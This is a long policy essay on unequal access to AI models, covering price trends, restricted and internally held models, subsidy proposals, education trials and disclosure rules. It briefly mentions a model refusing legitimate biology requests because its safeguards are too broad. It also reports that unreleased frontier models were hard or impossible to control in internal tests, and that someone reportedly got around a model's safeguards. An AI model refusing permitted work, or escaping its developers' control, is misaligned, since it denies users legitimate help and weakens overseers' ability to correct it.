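| 10 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 45 times | 18 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 13 months |

The middle row matches the earlier example from Google's price list, in which a long answer from Carbon cost about 45 times as much as a short one from Hydrogen. If Google's prices followed Epoch AI's trend, an answer as good as Carbon's would cost what Hydrogen's costs now in 11 to 18 months. Companies may give a capability away sooner to keep up with a rival. They may also have to wait longer if investors stop covering their losses, because that money may be keeping today's prices down, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article.

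The cost of OpenAI's latest models fell faster than this trend. On November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company had published its results for Astra 75 days earlier. Even at Epoch AI's fastest rate, the cost would have fallen only to about 41% of Astra's in that time.

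The comparison starts from an expensive model, though. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the two the same overall score. By the end of September, Astra was six points ahead on the company's index, judging by the differences in its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from time to time, so a lag of 75 days on one version might be zero on another.

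GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below the Sol model it replaced in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions. Free ChatGPT users get Luna, so the 75 days cover only the step from an expensive model to a cheaper one, and the step to the free plan has not happened yet.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Other firms can then sell access to the same model, which pushes its price down, and the developer can't take back the copies.

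In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

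These figures are a real example of g × L. Kimi was 93 days (L) and 31 points behind the frontier, so the frontier had been gaining roughly a third of a point a day (g). Ergo's gap was 45 points.

The lag also grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If 64 days were typical and a better open-weight model came out every four months, the lag would grow from 64 days at each release to about 186 just before the next, and average about 125.

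The lag shows no clear sign of shrinking. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. The lag also differs by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall figure for the best open-weight model. Smaller models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

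Benchmarks may have made the earlier lags look too short. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, which Raschka puts just over four months behind. They think newer models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that people pay Anthropic for. They warn against comparing models from different years on one set of tests, because each benchmark reflects what was hard when it was written. If they are right, open-weight models have caught up more in practice than Raschka's figures suggest.

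Few people will run a model as large as Kimi themselves, but others can use it through a website. Users dissatisfied with a free plan therefore have another option, a model about three months behind the frontier.

### The case for a lasting "token divide"

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone will not close the divide in access to intelligence. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a related argument about how intensively people use AI. He fears that justice and opportunity will go to those with the largest AI budgets, and gives the example of housing disputes, in which landlords hire lawyers and tenants don't.

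The argument is strongest for agents, which use far more tokens on a task than a chatbot uses on a question. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. At that rate, $20 a month would pay for about 28 tasks, and a law firm's $20,000 would pay for about 28,000. If the cost fell 13-fold, the same budgets would pay for about 361 and 361,000 tasks. The firm could still run a thousand times as many tasks, and the difference in the number of tasks would be 13 times as large.

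The extra tasks give the firm an advantage where it can use them against individuals, like the landlord in the earlier example whose agent contests every deposit, and cheaper tokens don't remove that advantage.

AI companies' spending has risen while prices have fallen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At a thirteenth of the price, four times the money would buy about 52 times as much AI of the same quality. However, this spending includes training new models and serving new customers, so its growth doesn't show that each customer needs a larger budget than before.

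The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, however, has fallen. GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, yet its cost per task was 31% lower, and 64% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Budgets grow when people give models larger jobs, or more of them. Households show little sign of doing so yet, since most Bank of America customers who paid for AI spent $20 a month or less. For now, the gap in token use is probably wider between organisations and individuals than between richer and poorer people.

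*Cut Off*, Anton Leicht's 2026 essay on access to frontier AI, argues that falling costs will make this year's best model cheap next year, but that a company whose competitors have next year's model will need that one. Such a company is behind by the g × L gap. Leicht also claims that the frontier gets more expensive from month to month. That was true of Astra, which started at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But its successor costs $8 and $40, and Anthropic also cut the price of its strongest models in November. The latest prices don't support a steady rise, although a better model may use more tokens on harder work.

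### Models for chosen users

Some models are unavailable even to people willing to pay. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave about 150 organisations a preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Leicht describes these organisations as a limited selection of US-based corporations. OpenAI also limited the release of its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-cyber.

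In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Both cost the same per token. They differ less than Axios suggests by calling Mythos the more powerful of the two.

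For most questions, a Mythos user has no better model than a Fable user, so a tenant, for example, loses nothing by being refused Mythos. But a small security firm may lose business to a competitor that has Mythos, and a biologist may find that Fable refuses a legitimate request. Anthropic has acknowledged that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad.

GPT-5.6 Sol differed because the restriction covered the whole model. Axios reports that OpenAI previewed it to "trusted partners" and selected organisations before a broader release. This gave them a head start on everything the model could do, including ordinary business tasks. The head start was short, since paying ChatGPT users also had Sol by late July.

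Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in steps. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to reach more security teams. Since the November release, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have been able to apply through two verification programmes. On November 30, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). As of December 2026, anyone can use Fable 5.2, subject to their plan, while Mythos 5.2 requires Anthropic's approval.

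Even government bodies have not always had early access to models. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this was the first time the institute had missed such tests of an Anthropic model.

### Nineteen days in June

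On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Its other models stayed available.

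The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

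Mythos came back first. In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to give it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

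The direct effect on what people know was probably tiny, since users could turn to Anthropic's older models or to a rival's. But the episode shows that a subscription doesn't guarantee access. Access also returned first to selected American organisations, which for several days had a model that nobody else could use at any price.

Other governments had already begun to worry about this kind of dependence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the new models had made middle powers (countries with some international influence, other than the United States and China) anxious about their cybersecurity. It also says that President Trump had just signed an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. The testing was voluntary, but if a developer agreed to it, the US government would see what a model could do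 a month before other countries did.

### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest models may not have reached even selected customers. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. They told her the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

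OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for training and its own use of models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

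The access lag, L, starts when anyone first uses a capability, including the developer's staff. Raschka and Artificial Analysis measure lags between public models, so their figures are too short by the time the company used the better model before releasing it, which outsiders can't easily determine. If a company never releases a model or an equivalent, L increases by a day every day and the gap keeps growing instead of settling at g × L.

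People outside the company can still benefit from what an internal model finds. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can now read the proof. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the models internal while giving outsiders access through particular products in science, mathematics and business. In both cases the company decides which problems the model works on, so a patient with a rare disease or a tenants' association can't ask it their own questions.

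Keeping a model internal could also increase rivals' lag. Mills lists rapid advances in AI research among the models' abilities. If a company uses its best model to build the next one, its g may rise while everyone else waits. It is unclear from her report how much this happens. A company that can't control a model may also be unable to use it fully itself.

### Protection and advantage

Restricting a model for security deliberately delays wider access so that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get similar tools. People without access also benefit, because a repaired browser or banking app protects everyone who uses it. In this respect, Mythos differs from an agent that haggles over a price, which benefits its user at the other side's expense.

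Open-weight models limit how long the best models' abilities can stay restricted. If they continue to trail the best models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly today's best abilities by the middle of 2027. Giving defenders a month's head start uses little of that time, but if new defenders are admitted slowly, some may get no head start. A town hospital that runs old software has to defend its systems just as a large bank does, but it is less likely to have staff who can apply for access and use the results.

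Leicht accepts that the security concerns are genuine, but he objects that restrictions also give the selected firms an economic advantage and the US government a political one. Start-ups and foreign companies lose the chance to discover what a new model is good for. An intelligence agency with early access might prefer to exploit the flaws a model finds before their owners repair them. A government that controls access could use that control to get its way in trade talks.

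Leicht expected the US security services to get access first, then trusted American firms, then vetted customers, and finally the public, which would get only limited products. The restoration of Mythos in June partly followed this order. Yet Fable 5.2 went on general sale in November, with an open price for developers, and Anthropic now takes applications for Mythos. So far Leicht has been right about the government's role but too pessimistic about public access. If companies started to keep their best models internal, his forecast would look much more accurate. Restricting a few dangerous uses also concedes far less than restricting a whole model, so the way Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos partly answers his objection, provided that the rules for choosing Mythos users are fair.

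Leicht proposes that countries without their own frontier models offer American companies sites and cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access. If Washington then tried to cut those countries off, the companies would lose revenue and lobby against it. Forethought, a research group, makes a similar proposal and adds that countries could make themselves harder to cut off by using frontier AI widely and investing in the companies that make it. Such deals would give a country some leverage in a long dispute, but they would probably not have prevented the immediate loss of Fable in June, when Anthropic began removing access on the day the order arrived.

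## What happens when access is given away or subsidised

A country that secures access to frontier models may still have many people who can't afford them. Several proposals would give people free access to a better AI model, paid for by taxpayers, institutions or the AI companies. Governments and charities have tried the same approach with educational television, home computers and broadband, with mixed results.

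### The proposals

Frazier wants Congress to create a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of tokens for every American. The Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified AI providers, and people could spend their allowance with any of them. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of the largest frontier model companies or from the Universal Service Fund, through which US telecoms companies pay for phone and internet access in rural areas, schools and poor households.

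Frazier doesn't say how large the allowance would be, so it is unclear which tier people would get. His example is Maria, a restaurant owner facing eviction whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges. ChatGPT's free plan no longer limits text chats that way, so Maria's problem today would more likely be a weaker model or a limit on uploading her lease.

Sam Altman's idea of "Universal Basic Compute" is vaguer. According to TechSpot, he suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. He didn't say who would pay or how big the share would be. Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025) reports that in 2025 Altman mentioned a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. Frazier objects that Universal Basic Compute would give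 one private company too much control.

Letting people resell their slice of computing power could also stop the policy from spreading knowledge. Suppose a slice is worth $5 a month to a household and $20 to a law firm. Both gain if the household sells it for $12, but the household then has the same assistant as before and the firm has more computing power. The policy would then be closer to a basic income.

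Altman has since moved further in that direction. In 2026 he favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities", as quoted by the commentator Weeks. In June he told Senator Bernie Sanders that the public should own part of the AI companies, though less than the 50% Sanders wants, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). People could spend the dividends on a subscription, but they could also spend them on anything else.

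A government can also run a model of its own. In 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model built with public money. Anyone can use it, but it was well behind the best models when it came out. Computing power is one obstacle. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Instead of training a model, a government could download one such as Kimi and pay only for the computing power to answer people's questions.

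Schools, universities and whole countries can instead buy licences from an AI company. Donner, in *Is Compute the New Airtime?*, points out that this access can feel free and unlimited to the user even though someone else is paying. Michel Davidoff, a former technology official at California State University, proposed in EDUCAUSE Review's *How Broadening AI Access Can Help Bridge the Digital Divide* that AI companies should bear the cost of giving poorer students the full paid version.

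| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the model | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Floor | Large AI companies, or the telecoms fund | The user, among certified providers | A token allowance of unspecified size |
| Universal Basic Compute | Not specified | OpenAI, in Altman's example | A share of a future top model |
| Public model | Taxpayers | A public body | Usually a model behind the frontier |
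| Institutional licence | The institution or government | The institution | Often a special education version |
| Free plans for poorer students | The AI company | The AI company | The full paid version |

### The cost

At list price, a $20 monthly plan for 100 million adults would cost $24 billion a year. Covering all of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $65 billion. The table shows how the cost for 100 million people depends on what they get and the price the buyer negotiates.

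| What each person gets | Cost per person a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|
| A $100 monthly plan | $1,200 | $120 billion |
| A $20 monthly plan | $240 | $24 billion |
| 12 long answers a month from Carbon | $58 | $5.8 billion |
| ChatGPT Edu at California State University's price | $25 | $2.5 billion |
| ChatGPT Edu at the University of California's price | $2 | $0.2 billion |

The last two rows use recent contracts for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities. California State University (Cal State) is paying $39 million over three years, according to Hyson's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026). Cal State has about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, according to 科技小蘑菇's *美国大学AI实验* (2026), a Chinese article. The University of California, a separate system, will pay $1.2 million a year, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M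 a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). Its one-year agreement began on December 1 and covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 staff, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

Cal State therefore pays nearly 12 times as much per person as the University of California. The two contracts may include different amounts of use, or OpenAI may have cut its price to win the second customer. Cal State staff who petitioned against the contract claimed that, apart from privacy and security, ChatGPT Edu differs little from the free version. If they are right, these prices are little help in estimating what it would cost to give everyone a better model.

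A national government would probably get a smaller discount than a university. OpenAI has a reason to charge universities little, because students may become paying customers after they graduate. A plan for all adults would include OpenAI's existing subscribers, who would stop paying for their own subscriptions. If 5 million of the 100 million people were already paying $20 a month, $1.2 billion of the $24 billion would replace their spending.

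Even so, the price could fall well below list. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Altman and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had discussed giving the whole country ChatGPT Plus for up to £2 billion. If £2 billion covered a year, it came to about £29 for each of the country's 69 million residents, compared with about £240 at list price.

The bill would also be smaller if the government paid only for what people used. In Epoch AI's poll, most users gave AI only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day of the week, so they would leave much of a $20 plan unused. Falling prices would also make any given level of quality cheaper. But agents could push the bill back up. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, and at that price, one agent task a day for 100 million people would cost about $26 billion a year.

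Paying by use can discourage use. Donner found that people with prepaid mobile data "dip and sip", using the internet sparingly because they are always aware of how much data is left. He expects scarcity to affect AI use in a similar way. Someone who isn't sure how to use an assistant needs to try things that may not work, which is harder to justify when each attempt uses up part of an allowance.

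Either way, the subsidy needs lasting funding. The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, a third of the $24 billion. Spending that money on tokens would leave less for the internet connections people need to use AI. Another US programme, the Affordable Connectivity Program, took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of about 23 million households until its money ran out in 2024.

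### Television, computers and broadband

*Sesame Street* began in 1969 to prepare young children, especially poor ones, for school. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service tested children before and after the first season and found that those who watched more learned more, whatever their background. Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalysed the data in *"Sesame Street" Revisited* (1975) and found that part of the children's gains came from the researchers encouraging some families to watch, for example with regular visits. Most American families got no such visits. Better-off children also tended to watch more, so Cook and colleagues concluded that the programme was probably widening the gap nationally, even though poor children learned from it.

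Kearney and Levine (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about *Sesame Street* in *Early Childhood Education by Television*. About a third of Americans lived where they couldn't receive the programme, often because the local station broadcast on UHF, a frequency band that many televisions picked up badly or not at all. Reception had little to do with how much parents cared about education, so Kearney and Levine could compare young children in areas with good and bad reception. Those with good reception were about 14% less likely to fall behind the normal school year for their age. The effect was larger for boys, black children and children in poorer areas. Kearney and Levine found no clear effect on how far the children eventually got in school or what they earned.

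Both conclusions could be right. Better-off children may have watched more, while each hour of viewing may have helped children without access to preschool more. A ceiling effect may also explain some of the difference. Few well-off children fall behind a school year, so Kearney and Levine's measure could hardly show whether *Sesame Street* put them further ahead.

Free computers have done less for learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren*, Fairlie and Robinson (2013) gave computers to a randomly chosen half of 1,123 pupils in 15 California schools who had none at home. By the end of the school year, those pupils used a computer for about two and a half hours more a week than the others, but their grades, test scores and attendance were no better or worse. The experiment was large enough to rule out even modest effects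 on these outcomes.

The Romanian government gave poor families a €200 voucher towards a computer if their income was below a set limit. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2011) compared families just below the limit with otherwise very similar families just above it. Children in the families that got vouchers became better at using computers but got significantly lower grades. They used the computers mostly for games.

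One Laptop per Child, a charity that designed cheap laptops for schools in poor countries, had its largest programme in Peru. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) reported a randomised trial in 318 rural primary schools. After 15 months, schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. Pupils used the computers a lot, but their scores in mathematics and language did not improve. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues) followed a larger group of 531 schools for ten years and again found no academic benefit, although pupils had better computer skills. Teachers received some training but made limited use of the laptops in class.

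These programmes gave computers only or mainly to poor children, so they couldn't widen the gap through greater use by the better-off, but programmes for everyone can. *Scaling the Digital Divide* (Vigdor, Ladd and Martinez, 2014) studied North Carolina pupils as home computers and fast internet spread, and concluded that giving both to everyone would probably widen gaps in mathematics and reading. *The Knowledge Gap* (Neuman and Celano, 2006) reported something similar after a foundation spent $20 million improving Philadelphia's neighbourhood libraries, including new computers. Children from poor and middle-income areas both used the libraries heavily, but middle-income children more often had an adult beside them who steered them towards harder material.

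Cheap broadband helped poorer adults find work. In 2011 the US internet company Comcast began offering it for $9.95 a month to low-income families with children at school. In *Wired and Hired*, Zuo (2021) compared eligible with ineligible people, before and after the offer began, in areas with and without Comcast. Employment and earnings rose among eligible people where the offer was available. Adults looking for work had an immediate use for the internet, whereas the children in California and Romania had no particular reason to use their new computers for schoolwork.

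The design of the programme seems to matter more than the technology. *Sesame Street* gave children lessons, while the computer programmes mostly gave them a machine and let them decide how to use it. A pupil can ask an AI assistant to explain fractions, which is something like watching *Sesame Street*, or have it do the homework, which is more like playing games on a free computer.

### What AI schemes have achieved so far

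Estonia's national scheme, AI Leap, tries to make the first kind of use more likely. For the 2025/26 school year, it covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Teachers got training and premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from August 2025. Students got their own app in late January 2026, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app on ChatGPT, but it responds to most requests with questions rather than a finished answer. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app to boost critical* describes how a student who asks about the properties of metals may first have to say what they already know.

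By March, 7,700 students, about 39% of those eligible, had activated an account. Just under half of them used it each week, so fewer than 20% of eligible students were weekly users. These figures are early, and AI Leap isn't trying to maximise use. Before the app arrived, though, between 64% and 90% of students used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, and many may prefer an assistant that just gives them the answer.

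Take-up also depended on the school. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on its author's interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. The biggest surprise was how much the schools differed. At some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools can't represent the country, but they show that a national licence can reach students unevenly.

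Nobody yet knows whether the app improves learning. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a 12-month randomised trial with about 20,000 students, according to OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*. Apolitical expected the first findings by the end of 2026. The scheme has meanwhile expanded to more general and vocational education, according to Eurydice, the EU's education information network.

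AI Leap's first year cost €4 million, split equally between the education ministry and private partners. That is about €160 per student and teacher, several times Cal State's price, but it presumably pays for much more than licences, since the scheme includes its own app and teacher training. In an assessment published by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's ethics centre warns that a supplier could raise its prices and make the scheme a burden on the state budget, and that a domestic alternative might be worse and less secure.

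California has even less evidence on learning. DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise* reports that Cal State signed its first contract with OpenAI, for $17 million, in January 2025 and renewed it this year. Neither the university nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison of what students learned with and without access. Some students at San Diego State University, a Cal State campus, want the new contract cancelled. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty leaders at the University of California called their own system's deal "unwise" and asked for a delay.

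In November 2025, OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go to anyone in India who signed up. The offer may have brought in many users, but there seems to be no published study of what they learned. It also adds less than it might seem to, because Go no longer comes with a better chat model than the free plan.

The best evidence that free AI can improve learning comes from classes with a teacher. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that asks pupils questions, with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account of the trial, reports that pupils whose maths lessons used it gained 0.258 standard deviations more over eight weeks than the others. Ghahramani equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year there adds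 only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. About 69% of pupils met the target for use, compared with the 5% he cites as typical when educational software is voluntary.

But pupils who were already stronger in maths gained the most, so the gap between strong and weak pupils grew. A trial in Nigeria had a similar result. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*, written by the trial's organisers, describes a six-week after-school programme in 2024 in which pupils used an AI tutor, mainly to learn English. The full evaluation, by De Simone and colleagues (2025), found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. The gain was larger for girls and for pupils who had started with better marks.

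These two trials compared pupils by their earlier results, not their parents' education, so they don't measure the knowledge gap directly. But they suggest that a scheme can fix low use and still help stronger pupils more.

A tool's design doesn't guarantee a gain either. OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode, which also guides students with questions, in a randomised trial of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary web search and videos, but showed no clear advantage in neuroscience (*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, 2026).

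### Does training help?

If many people don't know what to do with an assistant, teaching them may be more useful than buying them a better one. In February 2026 the US Labor Department published a national AI literacy framework setting out what worker training should cover, including how to direct an AI model and evaluate its answers. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped raise $500 million for RAISE US, a retraining initiative, according to Axios. If training cost $1,000 per person, that money would cover at most 500,000 people.

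The framework is guidance rather than a programme, and RAISE US is too new to have results. Neither has been tested in a trial that gives some people AI with training and others the same AI without it, and reports the results by level of education. The Argentine experiment came close, but everyone who got the assistant also got the short tutorial, so it can't show what the tutorial added.

Training can make people's work worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) compared business consultants who had no AI, those who had GPT-4, and those who had GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it. On tasks that suited the model, the training improved the quality of work slightly. On a task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, about 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60%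 of those who also had the training. The training may have made people more confident in the model without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

All the participants were highly educated, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result may not hold for a course for warehouse workers in 2026. It is still a good reason to test people on questions that the assistant gets wrong, because a course that teaches only prompting could leave them more easily misled without any other test showing it.

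More encouragingly, a simple list of topics that cost almost nothing helped beginners in Anand and Idan's study learn somewhat more with ChatGPT. A housing charity could give tenants a similar list of facts to include and questions to ask when they consult a chatbot about a deposit.

### Which gap would each proposal reduce?

The income gap in who pays for AI is still small, at 2.6 percentage points in Consumer Edge's data. The education gap in who uses AI at all is much larger, at 49% against 22% in the EU.

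An example with partly invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose everyone starts on the free model, which gives each user 10 useful answers a month, while the paid model would give 11. The table shows useful answers per 100 adults in each group, using the EU's shares of users.

| | High education | Low education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model for everyone | 490 | 220 | 270 |
| Paid model for everyone | 539 | 242 | 297 |
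| Paid model for the less educated only | 490 | 242 | 248 |
| Free model, with half the gap in use closed | 490 | 355 | 135 |

Giving everyone the paid model widens the gap, because a larger share of the highly educated group uses AI and so benefits. Limiting the subsidy to less educated people narrows the gap slightly, but getting more of them to use the free model narrows it far more. A subsidy would do as well only if the paid model were much better than the free one or attracted many new users itself.

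On this evidence, a Token Floor for every American would mainly address a small gap. It would do more if it went only to people with low incomes, but then some who qualify might never apply. A public model might also add little, since the free plans people already have may be better. It could still protect people if a company or a government suddenly withdrew a model, as happened with Fable in June.

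Licences that come with lessons and trained teachers address the larger gaps in use and conversion, and have the best evidence that people learn from them. But they cost more per person, and so far they have helped stronger pupils most. Training addresses the same gaps, but nobody has shown that it helps less educated people catch up.

The case for the Token Floor is stronger in disputes such as Maria's. In Anthropic's marketplace, people with the better model got better prices, and an opponent's model matters in a dispute even if few people pay for one. But a tenant may need help only rarely, and Frazier doesn't say whether unused tokens would carry over. If they did, a tenant who saved a $5 monthly allowance for a year would have $60 to spend on a dispute, enough for about 83 agent tasks at GPT-6.1 Sol's cost.

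## Rules for what companies must offer and disclose

Rules for AI companies would cost taxpayers much less than subsidies, but companies can respond by changing what they offer, including to free users.

As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor US federal or state law appears to limit how much worse a free model may be than a paid one. The AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to name the model. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for firms that build on them. The Act bans AI systems that exploit someone's economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, but giving poorer people a weaker model probably doesn't count. Sharp and colleagues argue that existing law is poorly suited to unequal agents because it deals best with a single, clearly defined wrong, whereas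 someone with a weaker agent may lose a little in each of many transactions.

### Telling users which model answered

A disclosure rule would require AI apps to show which model gave each answer and tell users when a fallback model takes over. It would also require companies to publish how their plans compare on the same health, legal and safety tests. These disclosures would help with errors and omissions that users can't see, and with switches to a weaker model that they may not notice.

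Companies could follow such a rule with little extra work, since they know which model gave each answer and already run many of the tests. Choosing the tests would be harder, because the gap between models depends on the test. In August, OpenAI's paid model barely led the free one on general health questions but was well ahead on clinicians' questions. A company could publish the first result to reassure free users or the second to sell them a subscription, so a regulator would have to choose the tests. Companies would also need to update the comparison whenever they changed a plan's default model, which OpenAI did several times for free users in 2026.

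The main objection to disclosure rules is that people ignore notices. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

Short notices shown when people are choosing work better. In *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (2011), Bryan Bollinger, Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen found that calories per purchase at Starbucks fell by 6% after New York City made chains put calorie counts on their menus. Almost all of the drop came from food rather than drinks.

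Disclosure can also lead sellers to improve a product to avoid a bad score. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose after Los Angeles County made restaurants display inspection grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues found in 2019 that the grades did not explain the fall in admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across southern California, and nearby counties without the grades showed the same fall. An AI company might likewise raise its published test scores without making everyday answers safer.

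A label such as "GPT-5.6 Luna" would probably help few people, since many ChatGPT subscribers aren't sure which plan they have. Users can act on a message that tells them a weaker model is now answering and when the stronger one will return. Nobody seems to have tested such messages in an AI app. A company could show one to a random half of the users who reach a limit, then compare how many in each half wait, check the answer elsewhere or upgrade. If the users who see the message mostly upgrade, it works as an advertisement and does little for people who can't pay.

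Companies already have a reason to tell free users that the paid model is better. They gain much less from telling subscribers that a weaker model has replaced the usual one, so a legal duty to disclose would make more difference in that case.

The closest US proposal is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bipartisan House bill introduced on March 26, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to require companies to publish their large models' results on standard tests. Companies would also have to describe their models' precautions on risky subjects, including medical questions and housing decisions. The bill covers models with more than 10 million monthly users, among others, and exempts fully open-source ones.

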